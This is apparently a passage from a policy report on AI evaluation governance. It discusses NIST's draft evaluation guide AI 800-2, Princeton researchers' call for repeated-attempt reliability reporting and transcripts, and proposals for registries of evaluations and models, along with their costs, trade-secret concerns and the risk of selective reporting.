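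NIST can require a common format when it runs the tests itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a model must work with the AITE programme's software interface to enter. Every result then has the same structure, but joining is voluntary.

### NIST's draft guide

NIST AI 800-2, the most detailed US government guidance on how to run an evaluation, is voluntary. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The guide covers automated benchmarks and is written for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI.

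The draft takes evaluators through defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, then designing and running the test, and finally analysing and reporting the results. It compares setting criteria in advance to preregistration in science. The comparison is only partly right, because an evaluator could keep the criteria in a private file and change them later.

NIST's draft guide already has some influence abroad. NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, refers readers to it for advice on evaluating agents. If the final version recommended a dated registration and a shared record, other governments might copy both, even though NIST can't require either.

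In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University support the draft's structure but want it to require more evidence of reliability. They describe tests of 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, models became steadily more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The same agent often got different results when it repeated a task under identical conditions.

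The draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own work. Suppose two models each solve 70% of tasks on average. The first always solves the same 70%, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. With five attempts per task, the first solves 70% of the tasks on all five attempts, but the second solves only about 17% of them that reliably. The second also solves nearly every task at least once, which makes it much more dangerous if an attacker can keep trying.

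An average score would hide this difference, so the researchers ask evaluators to report how much results vary on each task. They also strongly support the draft's suggestion to release transcripts, the full logs of what an agent did. Transcripts from a simulated customer service test showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, and the final scores alone would not have shown this.

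Faulty tasks can distort such measures too. When the Princeton team removed tasks with known grading errors from the customer service test, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. Before that, an agent looked overconfident when it solved a task correctly but the answer key was wrong. If a rule made everyone use the same format, their results would still contain this error.

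NIST's centre said it didn't plan to publish the comments it received, although people may be able to obtain them under disclosure rules. Unless the comments are public, readers may find it hard to tell whether a developer objected to a recommendation that NIST drops from the final guide, and why.

### Proposals for an AI registry

An AI counterpart to ClinicalTrials.gov would list evaluations from before they start until their results are available. Thomas and colleagues' proposed list of preregistered studies could be a starting point, but it relies on researchers choosing to take part. Developers would need a legal duty to register, or some benefit they could get only by registering.

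Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed registering the models themselves in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), arguing that governments need to know which large models exist. A model registry would complement a registry of evaluations. If each snapshot had an official number, evaluators could attach their results to the right version, and a regulator could see which snapshots had no registered tests. Developers create many snapshots, so the rule would have to say which ones must be registered, such as those that staff use for real work or that outside evaluators receive.

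In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart want developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations. Suppose a model fails to break into any of 100 test networks, and the developer concludes that it can't help criminals. The developer is assuming that the test networks resemble real ones, that it thought of the main ways criminals might use the model, and that it drew out the model's full ability. Under their proposal, regulators would require a justification for each assumption and halt development if the developer couldn't provide one.

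Declared assumptions would help an analyst decide which results to combine. If one evaluator assumes a lone attacker with a small budget and another assumes a skilled team, their scores measure different risks. But Barnett and Thiergart concede that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so a rule that automatically halted development when they weren't justified could stop nearly every advanced model. A rule that only required developers to declare their assumptions would be much easier to introduce.

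Cost is an obvious objection to all three proposals. If registering and reporting a test took two days of staff time, the developer in the example would spend 80 days on its 40 tests, or about four months of one person's work. That is a minor expense for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a similar burden per test could deter a small university team. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and SB 813 directs officials to accept reports prepared for similar rules where they can. If several states and the EU accepted the same record, a developer would only have to fill it in once.

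Developers also want to protect trade secrets, because a detailed protocol might reveal what a new model can do or when it will appear. SB 53 already lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires them to describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. A registry could follow the same procedure and publish only each entry's number, date and broad subject until the model's release. Companies might redact too much, so someone with access to the full versions would have to check a sample.

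Companies could also comply with a compulsory registry without disclosing anything useful. In trial registries, drug companies left outcome fields blank, and European sponsors uploaded documents without real results. AI companies might split one test into many trivial entries or write plans loose enough to fit any outcome. Software can reject blank fields and copy settings from the harness, but only a knowledgeable person can tell whether a plan is too vague. The registry would therefore need a budget for reviewers as well as for a website.

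Registration is less likely than a fixed protocol to lock in weak methods, because a registry can accept any method as long as the evaluator describes it before seeing the results and reports what happened. A data format carries more risk than a registry, because evaluators may need fields that nobody has thought of yet. Its managers would have to update it regularly and keep older records readable.

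Registration also can't work if officials treat a missing entry as proof that no test took place. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information. A registry containing only the 12 tests in the developer's system card would look complete to anyone who didn't know about the other 28.
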